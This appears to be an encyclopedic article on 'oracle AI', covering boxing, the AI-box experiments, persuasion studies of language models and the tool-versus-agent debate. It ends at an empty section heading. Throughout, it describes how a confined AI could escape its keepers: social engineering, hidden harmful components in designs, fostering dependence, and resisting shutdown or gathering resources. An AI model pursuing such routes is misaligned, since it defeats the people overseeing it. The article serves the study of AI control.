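# Oracle AI: proposals for a machine that only answers questions, from boxing to language models

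## What an oracle AI is and how the idea began

An oracle AI, or oracle, is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would affect the world only by answering questions. It would not operate equipment, spend money or write to anyone except the person who asked, and people would decide what to do with its answers. Its proponents hope to benefit from a mind far better than any human one while leaving every action to people. Critics doubt that answers are as harmless as they look, and some also doubt that an oracle would be worth much compared with a machine that can act.

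Suppose an engineering firm wants a better bulldozer. It could give the job to an agent, which in this field means a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. The agent might order steel, book a machine shop, run trials in a quarry and deliver the finished vehicle. An oracle given the same request would send back text, such as dimensions, a parts list and perhaps an explanation of why the new blade digs deeper. The firm's engineers would read it and, if it convinced them, build the bulldozer themselves.

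This arrangement raises no special worry when the program has ordinary ability, because engineers can check the design line by line. But the proposals mostly concern superintelligence, a system much better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. With such a system, the firm might confirm in the quarry that the blade digs deeper but still not understand why, or not notice what else the design does.

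Most versions of the idea also box the machine, which means confining it physically and in software so that its only channel to the world is one its keepers control. It might sit in a sealed room, for example, with no network connection and a single text terminal. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) defines an oracle as a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and can be reached only through text messages. But keepers can box any AI, including one designed to run factories. The word "oracle" describes the machine's job without specifying how it works inside. *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading-group guide to a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, allows for both an oracle that is a mere tool and one that is a full agent whose only permitted action is to answer.

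### Breaking out, and working through the answers

A confined machine could do harm by escaping its enclosure. It might find a flaw in the software around it, or a network cable that somebody forgot to unplug, and copy itself to another computer. This is a security engineering problem with familiar remedies, such as thicker walls, fewer wires and no moving parts that the machine can control. Armstrong thinks a well-designed physical box would block every escape route except through people.

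The other route is through the answers themselves, and it needs no escape. The engineers asked for a design because they meant to act on it, so anything useful the machine writes will have effects outside the box. The bulldozer's control unit might contain a component that nobody on the team fully understands; Armstrong describes brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills". Or the machine might argue persuasively that the next model would be far better if it had a direct connection to the quarry. Getting past a safeguard by persuading or deceiving the people who run it is called social engineering, and Armstrong considers it the oracle's fastest way of gaining power. The oracle could also gain power more slowly, without anyone lying, if the firm and then the whole economy came to depend so heavily on its answers that no one dared to switch it off.

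Boxing an oracle can't stop it from influencing people through its answers, because the answers have to leave the box. If no influence could get out, the machine would be useless. Later proposals therefore differ mainly in how they handle this influence. Some designers limit the answer to a choice from a short list, and others try to ensure that the machine gains nothing from what readers do.

### Why a goal can make a machine seek resources

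The usual explanation for why a machine that designs bulldozers might act this way is that it would have instrumental goals, which are things worth having because they help with something else. It wouldn't need to be malicious or dislike being confined. Similarly, a woman who wants to visit her sister in another city wants a train ticket only because she needs it for the trip.

A system whose goal is to return the best bulldozer design it can would have a reason to acquire more computers, because working out how a blade moves through wet clay takes a great deal of computing, and more computing gives a more accurate result. It would also have a reason to seek access to the outside world, since measurements from real quarries would help, and to stop its keeper from turning the power off halfway through, since it would then produce no design. Computing power, information and continued operation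 would also be useful for designing a bridge or a cancer drug, so people who worry about advanced AI expect systems with a wide range of final goals to pursue the same few intermediate ones.

The LessWrong wiki, part of a forum where much of this debate took place, describes the extreme case. An oracle works out that it could answer more accurately if it turned everything outside its box into "computronium", a hypothetical form of matter arranged solely for computation. This would kill all existing life as a by-product.

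However, this reasoning holds only if the system chooses its steps by what they lead to, its picture of the world includes the computer it runs on and the people who can unplug it, and its goal rewards better answers without limiting how it gets them. A participant in the forum discussion *What's the problem with Oracular AIs?* questions the last condition. The participant argues that an oracle asked for an excellent battery, but with too little computing power to produce one, will give a bad or expensive battery or copy something from Wikipedia rather than scheme for more computing power, because that is its best effort.

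This is right about a system whose goal is to answer with what it has, but wrong about one whose goal is the best answer attainable. The second system would count a mediocre battery today as a loss compared with a superb one after an upgrade. It therefore matters a good deal exactly which goal the builders have given the machine, and whether they can tell. Whether a machine that answers questions must have a goal at all is another dispute, which took shape only in 2008.

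### From Good to Vinge

Worries about controlling a thinking machine are about as old as the computer. Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that people might keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing expected our species to feel greatly humbled even so. He was talking about switching a machine off, not limiting it to answering questions.

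I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, came closer to this idea in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

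Readers usually remember the explosion and overlook the condition, which anticipates the oracle idea because the machine contributes to safety by telling us something. The condition is also circular. People need the advice because they do not know how to control the machine, but they can rely on the advice only if the machine is already docile. An engineer can test a bulldozer design in a field and walk away if it fails, but it is much harder to think of a safe way to test advice on controlling the machine that gave it.

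In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) made nanotechnology widely known, proposed something more practical, a sealed laboratory for experiments with dangerous microscopic machines. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a later chapter that restates the plan, explains why scale makes it plausible. A large laboratory could fit in a few cubic microns, and a wall one centimetre thick is to a micron-sized device what a wall kilometres thick is to a person. Researchers could build whatever they liked inside, and a spark of static electricity would be enough to incinerate the contents.

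Drexler thought about superhuman machines in a similar way, though our summary of his view comes from an opponent, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge. According to Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Drexler agreed that such machines were coming and that they threatened the human position, but he held that people could surround them with rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use those results safely. For the firm with the bulldozer, this means a machine that works behind a wall and engineers who check its drawings before anyone cuts metal. The comparison with the sealed laboratory is weaker than it looks, because a boxed superintelligence writes the report that people read about it, which a microscopic device in a sealed chamber does not do.

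Vinge presented his reply at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He described Drexler's scheme as Good's machine "with a dose of caution" and called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He supported this with a thought experiment in which you are a prisoner in your own house, with limited data access to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge writes that there is little doubt that, over some years of your time, you would come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free".

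One day for the jailers is a million days, or roughly 2,700 years, for the prisoner. An hour outside is about 114 years inside, and a minute is nearly two years. Vinge's scenario requires only "a period of years", and the prisoner would have ten years to plan in a little over five minutes of the jailers' time. If a jailer took two minutes to read a message and type a reply, the prisoner would have almost four years to decide on the next sentence.

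The speedup gives the prisoner more time to think, but not more messages or more facts about the jailers. An hour's conversation with a reply every two minutes contains thirty replies, however many decades the prisoner spends on them, and a mind can learn only so much from thirty short texts. Vinge called a merely fast mind "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He argued that a real superintelligence would be better than people in kind as well as in speed, so the fast prisoner is the easy case for the jailers. That is fair, but his claim that the prisoner could get free still rests on "little doubt", which is an intuition about what persuasion can do. Nobody tested even a rough version of it until the AI-box experiments that began in 2002, in which one person played the machine and another the guard.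 Vinge also assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, as a human would, but a machine's motive would have to come from instrumental goals.

In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the slightly altered text that appeared in the *Whole Earth Review*, the prisoner simply comes up with "a way to escape". The symposium version is more interesting because the jailers follow advice that seems good to them, and doing so frees the prisoner.

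Vinge also argued against building rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it clearly less able than a machine without them, and that competition between people would then favour the dangerous kind. The same pressure applies to a machine that may only answer questions. A firm with an agent could have new bulldozers built while the engineers at a more cautious rival are still reading their oracle's answers.

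### Where the name came from

None of these writers proposed an "oracle AI" under that name, though Vinge complained in 1993 that decision-support programs were too "oracular", meaning that they informed the user without taking enough guidance in return. Theoretical computer scientists had long used "oracle" for an imaginary black box that solves any instance of a given problem in one step. A 2013 essay, excerpted on the blog kottke.org under the title *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, instead connects the AI term with the priestess at Delphi, who gave seekers her wisdom in cryptic verse.

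The LessWrong wiki states that Bostrom was the first to suggest the name, while Pablo, in *Oracle AI*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that he "apparently" was. An early exchange on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, supports this. In a message dated 11 December 2005, Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, quotes another member, Michael Wilson, who had compared somebody's proposal to Bostrom's "preferred option" of building an Oracle. Bostrom replied that "preferred" might be too strong, but he did not object to the name. By the end of 2005, then, people on the list already associated the term with him and used it without a definition, which suggests that he had coined it somewhat earlier, in a talk or text that the exchange does not identify. By August 2008 the term was in common use. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that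 someone proposes the Oracle AI strategy "every now and then", and went on to attack it. He added in a comment that he re-examined the concept every year or so because Bostrom thought it might be important.

In the 2005 message, Bostrom also explained that he liked the idea because it seemed easier to specify the goal of answering questions, under some simple constraints, than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would wish. His example was an instruction to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using specified circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. Each limit is meant to block an instrumental goal. Five seconds leaves little room for a long plan, and specifying the circuits rules out acquiring others. Bostrom admitted that everything depended on finding safe rules against failures such as the computronium scenario. Given such rules, people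 could ask for a cure for cancer, or for advice on how to build more ambitious AI, which is close to what Good had hoped for forty years earlier.

Wilson thought an oracle would be much easier to build than the alternatives then under discussion, but still tremendously dangerous to have around. He wrote that anyone who asks it for a plan of action lets it reshape the world as far as it can "by using you as intermediary". He also feared that someone would soon ask it how to build a less restricted AI for private ends. Bostrom replied to the worry about misuse that any method of building the first powerful AI raises the problem of who controls it, and that reckless people without an oracle might build something worse directly. He had less of an answer to the worry that an oracle could act through the people who follow its plans. Even if an oracle keeps to its time limit and permitted circuits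 while writing ten pages on a bulldozer, the firm will still build what those pages describe.

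## The AI-box experiments, 2002 to 2008

In March 2002 Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, ran a rough test of a claim like Vinge's by playing the confined AI himself.

Yudkowsky's *AI-Box Experiments* (2002) presents the dispute as a conversation he expected readers to recognise. One person proposes keeping an AI boxed until its programmers are convinced it is safe. Another replies that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than people, would persuade them to release it however good the box was, because "Humans are not secure." The first person replies that a keeper can always say no, and can't imagine any words that would persuade one to release the AI.

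Michael Wiik, a sceptic, called Yudkowsky's experiment ridiculous and asked what it would prove. Yudkowsky replied that it was meant to show people who could not imagine being persuaded that they were wrong. This aim was fairly modest, because he needed to change the minds of only a few confident gatekeepers and did not need to be superhuman to do so. If an ordinary person can talk their way out, a gatekeeper's inability to imagine being persuaded is no evidence about what a machine could do.

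### The rules of the game

One player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, and they talk by text in a private channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may decide beforehand never to let the AI out. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays them, with $10 at stake in the first game and $20 in the second. The only agreed rules in those two games were secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol after the second game, and says he had voluntarily followed the protocol's rules for the AI player in both.

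The AI player may lie, threaten and promise anything within the fiction, but may not offer the gatekeeper anything real. The gatekeeper must keep talking, but may otherwise resist by any means, including bad logic and dropping out of character. The protocol expressly allows the gatekeeper to reply, "I don't care how you were built, I'm not letting you out."

The gatekeeper cannot set tests that the AI might fail. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player may say that the AI has provided one, and within the game the cure works. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player may declare that the week has passed. The AI player also decides what the gatekeeper finds when inspecting the machine's source code. The gatekeeper alone has the power and the recognised right to decide whether to release the AI, so there is no committee to consult.

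The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper deliberately releases it. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count, and neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept the blueprint for a nanotechnology factory, although a real AI could use such a blueprint to escape. This is a large omission for an oracle, because engineers could build every bulldozer the machine designed, including the hidden components, and still win the game as long as they did not release it.

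Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky explained that he did not want people to read a transcript and conclude that they would not have fallen for it. If they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to believe they were immune. He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password".

### Who got out

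Nathan Russell let Yudkowsky out in March 2002, and David McFadzean did the same that July. McFadzean knew about the first release but had still believed that nothing could persuade him.

At first, Yudkowsky would play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded to let the AI out. Then others began offering him thousands of dollars if he could get out. A gatekeeper who gave in would now lose that money, instead of forgoing $10 or $20. He doubted that these challengers really thought persuasion impossible, but the money tempted him, and he played three more games after checking that they could afford to lose. He won the first, against Carl Shulman, and lost the next two, against Russell Wallace and a player known as D. Alex. He wrote in 2008 that he had stopped there because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He disclosed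 only that his method involved no clever trick and that he had done it "the hard way".

Justin Corwin played the AI far more often than Yudkowsky. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, Corwin ran 26 games with no time limit and approached his opponents himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. The entry says the two men got out of the box on "many - but not all" occasions but gives no separate count for Corwin, so the success rate for the largest set of games can't be calculated from it.

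Later players have had mixed results too. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage, who had picked opponents by accepting the highest bids, reported two losses after an earlier win. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes how the gatekeeper gave in during a game between two people who lived together and had no money at stake.

### What a few releases can establish

If the games were honest, they show that a person who has resolved to say no can still give in. Their honesty is hard to check because the reports come from the players. Yudkowsky's two losses are evidence against collusion, since someone arranging the results is unlikely to have chosen to lose the games with the most money at stake. A gatekeeper might also have given in for reasons outside the fiction, for example because news of a release would make the public take dangerous AI more seriously. The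 protocol forbids the AI player from appealing to such reasons, and Yudkowsky says he followed it, but the transcripts are secret, so nobody else can confirm this.

The games can't show how often gatekeepers would give in. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if his five gatekeepers had been a random sample of the public, three releases in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were volunteers from a small circle of people interested in AI, and at least one took part mainly to see how it was done. Shulman later wrote that he had meant to be indifferent to the money, and that he doubted Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. The results fit that view, since gatekeepers released the AI in both games with trivial stakes and in one of the three with high stakes, but five games are too few to settle it.

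A low rate would not be very reassuring anyway, because a keeper has to refuse every time. If a keeper had a 1% chance of giving in each day, and the days were independent, the chance of at least one release in a year would be about 97%. The days would not be independent, since a keeper who has refused fifty times has probably heard the best arguments already. Even so, somebody running a real box would want to know whether the daily chance was 1% or one in a million, and far too few of these games have been played to tell.

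A person played the AI in these games, so the results do not establish an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do. A gatekeeper's refusal to release the AI shows only that this person failed to persuade this gatekeeper within a few hours. A release is more informative, because a better persuader would presumably have succeeded too.

But the rules deny the gatekeeper protections that a real laboratory could provide. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a role-playing game's forum, Byzantine Laser suggested giving control of the machine's outside links to people who have little or no contact with it. Another participant relayed a colleague's comparison to real prisons, where many inmates presumably argue for their release and very few get out that way. A prisoner has to convince a system with checks and penalties, which is much harder than convincing one guard. Yudkowsky's protocol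 lists committees of gatekeepers as a possible variant, but he said he had no time to try it.

### How persuasive real systems are

In the 2002 AI-box experiments, a person had to play the AI because no machine could hold such a conversation. Language models now can. They are neural networks trained to predict text and then used to produce it, and researchers have measured how well they persuade people.

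In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a neutral topic.

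The models moved opinion by about 13 points. Members of the public moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, reached 8.3, even though they had chosen the policies themselves and had been paid to prepare. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their score rose to 9.7, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the kind of persuader.

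Most of this advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply and began within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters, and their checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Vinge's prisoner had unlimited time to think between short messages, but these models gained by putting more into each message. This gives some support to later proposals to limit an oracle's output, though the restricted models were still as persuasive as champion debaters.

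In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on a new donation was undetectable after four and a half months. This fading matters less for a boxed machine, because the persuasion only has to last until the keeper lets it out.

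Political persuasion is the best-studied case. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found seven leading models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But participants in survey experiments are paid to discuss the chosen topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a chatbot that had to work its arguments into conversations about other things.

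They built their own assistant and had registered voters from three American states use it for ordinary tasks for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's assistant argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

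Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. In a vote on the policy, these effects would correspond to shifts of roughly 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The hidden effect was small partly because the assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users in the group never encountered it. But the estimated effect on those who did was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and users whose habits gave the assistant more openings received more than twice as many arguments without changing their views any further. The hidden arguments were also short, typically 54 words in a conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

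A keeper would be harder to persuade than these participants in some respects. Changing a survey rating had no consequences for them, and the most that anyone could give away was £1. A trained keeper would know that the machine might be trying to get out, would break a rule by helping it, and might need a colleague's agreement. In other respects a keeper would be more vulnerable. A keeper might talk to the same oracle for months, mostly about the oracle's own work, which would give the oracle more openings than the assistant had. The oracle would also be much more capable than any system in these studies. There is no way to convert a 13-point shift on an opinion scale into the chance that a keeper lets the oracle out, but the results make it hard to argue that skill in persuasion stops at the level of the best humans.

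Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in the text, where outside auditors can look for it. When their users rated how much a chatbot was trying to persuade them, the openly persuasive one scored 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral one, and even the stealthy one scored 0.13 higher. False claims are harder to catch. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The people guarding an oracle may therefore notice that it is trying to persuade them well before they can tell whether its reasons are true.

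## The argument that answering questions requires goals, 2008 to 2012

An oracle would try to manipulate its keepers only if it had a reason to, and many people who proposed one thought it would have none. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, posted in August 2008, Yudkowsky described how the proposal usually came up. Someone would suggest an AI that "would just answer questions" and so would need no goals. Nobody would then have to make it "Friendly", Yudkowsky's term for an AI that cares about everything people care about. Making an AI Friendly is the problem most researchers now call alignment.

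Yudkowsky replied that the machine needs goals to decide how to think. Almost every possible string of text is a wrong answer or no answer at all, so a machine that regularly produces excellent answers must have some process for finding them. He measured the power of such a process by how rare answers that good are among all the possibilities. If only one blade design in a billion billion beats the bulldozer firm's current one, a program that finds it has in effect made about sixty yes-or-no choices correctly.

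A search this powerful needs a target, and an oracle's target is a good answer to the question. Yudkowsky argued that this target creates subgoals, such as choosing efficient methods, acquiring the necessary information and improving the machine's own code. The usual worries about instrumental goals then apply. He also mentioned a cruder failure, in which a machine built to answer questions quickly and with little effort fills the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions.

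He thought people overlooked all this because answering a question doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. A man who is asked the time says "7:30" without noticing that he wanted to reply, or that he relied on a carefully engineered watch and on having learned as an infant to turn his head. The example shows that a simple answer can depend on a great deal of earlier optimisation. But the watch, which is also a product of that optimisation, tells the time very well with no goals of its own, although its maker had them.

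### Two attempts to get around the problem

Some people accepted that an oracle needs a goal and proposed adding a ban on side effects. The machine would assign infinite negative utility, the worst possible score, to any effect on the world that did not pass through its answers. Yudkowsky objected that no physical machine can obey this rule. A spinning hard drive's gravity might move objects outside the room by the width of a neutron, and chaotic systems such as the weather can amplify tiny disturbances into large ones. Every option, including doing nothing, therefore breaks the rule and scores minus infinity, so the machine has no basis for choosing. Even a tiny risk of breaking the rule gives an option this score, because any probability above zero multiplied by minus infinity is still minus infinity.

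Yudkowsky admitted that this was a silly version of the proposal, though he had heard people make it. A large finite penalty would avoid the arithmetic. So would a list of permitted effects, like the instruction Bostrom suggested in 2005, which let the machine move electrons around in specified circuits. But somebody would still have to define which effects count, because nothing in physics separates answering the programmers as they intended from the other effects of running the machine. Yudkowsky concluded that building an oracle was a hard alignment problem, though he said explicitly that he was not calling it impossible.

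Others hoped to use an oracle to avoid solving alignment themselves. Yudkowsky pointed out that an oracle that can correctly answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" must already contain a solution to the whole alignment problem. This is true of an oracle that can answer any question, but one that knows only about blades and soil can be useful without knowing what is right.

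The builders may not need the solution in advance. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, did not know which moves it would make, but they knew what counts as winning. Nobody has a comparable test for "the right thing". An oracle might also work out what people value without caring about it, in which case it could answer correctly and still be dangerous to ask.

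### What commenters proposed instead

One commenter expected a forecasting oracle to arrive before a question-answering one. It would predict what came next from past data, and even asking it an ordinary question would be hard. This was a good guess, since language models began as predictors of text.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, described a similar machine in more detail. It would take in data, use them to update one enormous probability distribution, and stop. People could then look up how likely one event was given another. Legg compared it to GZIP, a program that compresses files, because compressing data well requires predicting them well. He saw no reason for such a machine to want more resources, though he thought people might misuse its output or modify it to collect its own data.

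Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligent predictor would have to model the programs in the world, and might do so by running them. If someone asked it what a typical unfriendly AI would do, its model might include a working one. And if it searched through arbitrary programs for those that predicted best, the best one might be a self-improving AI. Legg conceded that running arbitrary programs could be a problem, but said he meant a much simpler statistical method running on a vast computer.

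Yudkowsky then asked whether this simpler machine could infer Newton's laws, since it would otherwise fall well short of an oracle. Legg guessed that the plain version could not, but that a version using another standard technique might approximate the laws' effect. He added that such a machine could still make a fortune predicting financial markets. They came close to agreeing that a limited predictor could be safe, but did not find one that was both clearly safe and able to discover new physics.

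Yudkowsky kept returning to the idea because Bostrom was one of the few people he did not disagree with lightly. The version he had in mind was a "Friendly Oracle AI", whose builders had done all the hard work of alignment and which could refuse to give a harmful answer. He wanted to know how much safer an already aligned AI would be if it were limited to answering questions. Most people who proposed oracles had hoped that this limit would spare them the work of alignment.

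### Karnofsky's Google Maps

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's employer, in which he argued that this discussion had neglected a simpler possibility. A forum member reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that would lead it to trick anyone into taking it.

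Karnofsky called such a program a tool. He said that tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Where programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose whether to build an agent or a tool. Karnofsky considered it a category error to say that a tool "wants" anything, and he saw no need to box it. If it needed more data, it could display a recommendation for collecting them.

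Karnofsky had developed the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute. In emails they later published (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky wrote out a short program and asked Tallinn which part of it was dangerous. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action whose outcome scores highest.

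Tallinn chose the prediction function. He thought Karnofsky had hidden all the difficulties in it, and asked what would guarantee that a very hard calculation had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky replied that a computer must be able to estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, as people do. He saw only a formula operating on data.

Tallinn also pointed out that anyone could turn the tool into an agent by adding a few lines of code. His example was a program that repeatedly asks the tool which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends that data. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy, and that even an unmodified tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* later argued that competition would favour agents. But Karnofsky's claim was about how the tool behaves before anyone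 modifies it.

### Where they disagree

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, allowed that a tool of this kind might be the best design, but denied that it was obviously safe. He first objected to the instruction to try every possible action, which no real program could do. Even with a Rubik's Cube, where a computer can work out exactly what any sequence of moves will do, people needed about thirty years to establish that twenty moves are always enough and sometimes necessary. They succeeded by inventing new algorithms and running them on a cluster of computers. A tool that outperformed people on harder problems would also have to invent and run new programs, so it would be much more complex than Karnofsky's few lines suggest.

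Displaying the program's reasoning was a bigger problem. Deep Blue's full reason for moving a pawn was a tree of billions of possible continuations, which no person could read. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, biologists may have no way to check its reasoning. The program has to select what to show them. Builders might design it to select the explanation that leaves the user with the most accurate beliefs, but it would then be choosing its words by their effect on a person.

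Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example from a forum member, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The prediction was accurate, the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. Scoring explanations by their outcomes would not solve the problem, because the machine might then say something false to bring about an outcome it scores as good.

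Karnofsky responded in the comments with a design that would print plans and answer questions about them, using a fixed procedure with nothing to maximise. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could do this well. He gave the example of a plan to rescue someone's grandmother from a burning house that would destroy her music collection. A complete list of the plan's effects would be too long to read, and a short list would require a judgement about whether the music matters. Karnofsky answered that programmers had repeatedly solved such problems. He cited Google Maps, which produced a map he could read even though he could not have understood its internal calculations.

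Both men therefore accept that a program could compute a plan and display it without carrying it out. They disagree about whether displaying the plan can remain a mechanical step once plans become too complicated for people to follow. If it can, a tool differs in kind from an agent, because it does not choose outputs for their effects. But if the program has to choose its explanations by predicting how readers will react, then it pursues a goal when it explains, and the tool is an agent with a narrow range of actions.

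Karnofsky can keep the difference in kind between a tool and an agent if the program follows a crude rule, such as reporting every expected death and every cost above a million dollars, without predicting the reader's reaction. But such a program would sometimes leave out the music collection, or something much more important.

### Searching for an answer and having preferences about the world

*Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019), a post on the same forum, distinguishes systems that search for the solution to a mathematical problem from systems that systematically push their surroundings towards a particular state. The earlier argument tends to treat the two as the same. The post compares a computer that solves a certain kind of equation very quickly with one that solves the same equations and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The first computer may even be the better solver.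 The post cites parts of *Dreams of Friendliness*, and a passage about tools in Bostrom's 2014 book, as arguments that seem to switch from one sense to the other.

A program can search for the best answer without having any preference about the real world, and the argument slides from one to the other. Suppose a bulldozer firm has a program that tests a billion blade shapes in a simulated quarry and prints the one that moves the most simulated clay. The program can search efficiently by abandoning a family of shapes after a few poor results, and it can consult any soil measurements the engineers have loaded. Shutting it down halfway through would not change any blade's score, and those scores are all it evaluates.

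To decide for itself to send for measurements from a real quarry, however, the program would have to consider actions outside the simulation, predict their results, and prefer a future in which it had better data. Acquiring more computers, resisting being switched off, or wording its answer so that the engineers built the blade would require similar preferences. A program can search for a faster version of its own code and only print the result, but installing that version without permission is an action in the world.

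Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that an oracle needs a search and a target. The conclusion that the machine would gather resources also requires the premise that it chooses among actions in the world by their consequences. That premise is true of an agent whose only permitted action is to answer, but not of the blade program.

The two kinds of system are not always easy to distinguish, however. A commenter on the 2019 post imagined a machine that searches through possible programs, predicts which one will give it an answer soonest, and runs it. One candidate might make the computer's circuits emit radio signals, reach a nearby wireless router and steal money to buy more hardware. If the machine predicted that this program would be quickest, it would run it, even though nobody had given the machine a preference about the world. Builders could prevent this particular outcome by having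 the machine optimise a fixed formula that estimates speed, instead of speed itself.

Another commenter pointed out that training, which repeatedly adjusts a system to improve its score, can turn a system that only searches into one that steers its surroundings. This is harder to rule out because developers now train their most capable systems rather than writing out each step of the reasoning. They can leave out Karnofsky's instruction to carry out the plan and still not know what the trained system has learned to prefer.

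A search can also be dangerous even if the machine has no preferences, because the plan it finds may be harmful. *Tools versus agents* gives the simple example of a machine that is asked how to prevent human suffering and suggests killing everyone as one plan and curing all diseases as another. Any reader would reject the plan to kill everyone, but in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalised dialogue, the researcher John Wentworth argues that the problem becomes much worse for hard tasks. He imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. He thinks most of the plans near the top would involve acquiring power and resources, and that most ways of doing that would harm people. Readers might have to reject a great many plans, and might not recognise the harmful ones.

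Wentworth's claim about "most" plans is an intuition, because nobody has counted them. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, tested the argument by replacing the cure for cancer with other tasks. It clearly fails for beating a chess grandmaster, and Ngo guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. The argument is worded the same way for each task, so whether it holds for curing cancer must depend on something else.

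One commenter suggested that whether a safe system could handle a task depends mostly on how easy the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. On this view, a safe system could probably handle the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard but isolated, while starting a billion-dollar company is hard and also depends on the outside world. A proof is also unusually safe to accept because a computer can check every step before anyone relies on it, whereas doctors have to test a cancer drug on patients.

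## The 2012 analysis of how to confine an answering AI

In June 2012, a month after Karnofsky published his critique, *Minds and Machines* published *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), a long study of methods for controlling an oracle. The three Oxford researchers assumed that an oracle might have dangerous goals of its own, without trying to settle whether it would have any. Armstrong covered the same methods more briefly in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which also explains why he thought oracles worth pursuing.

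### The machine they had in mind

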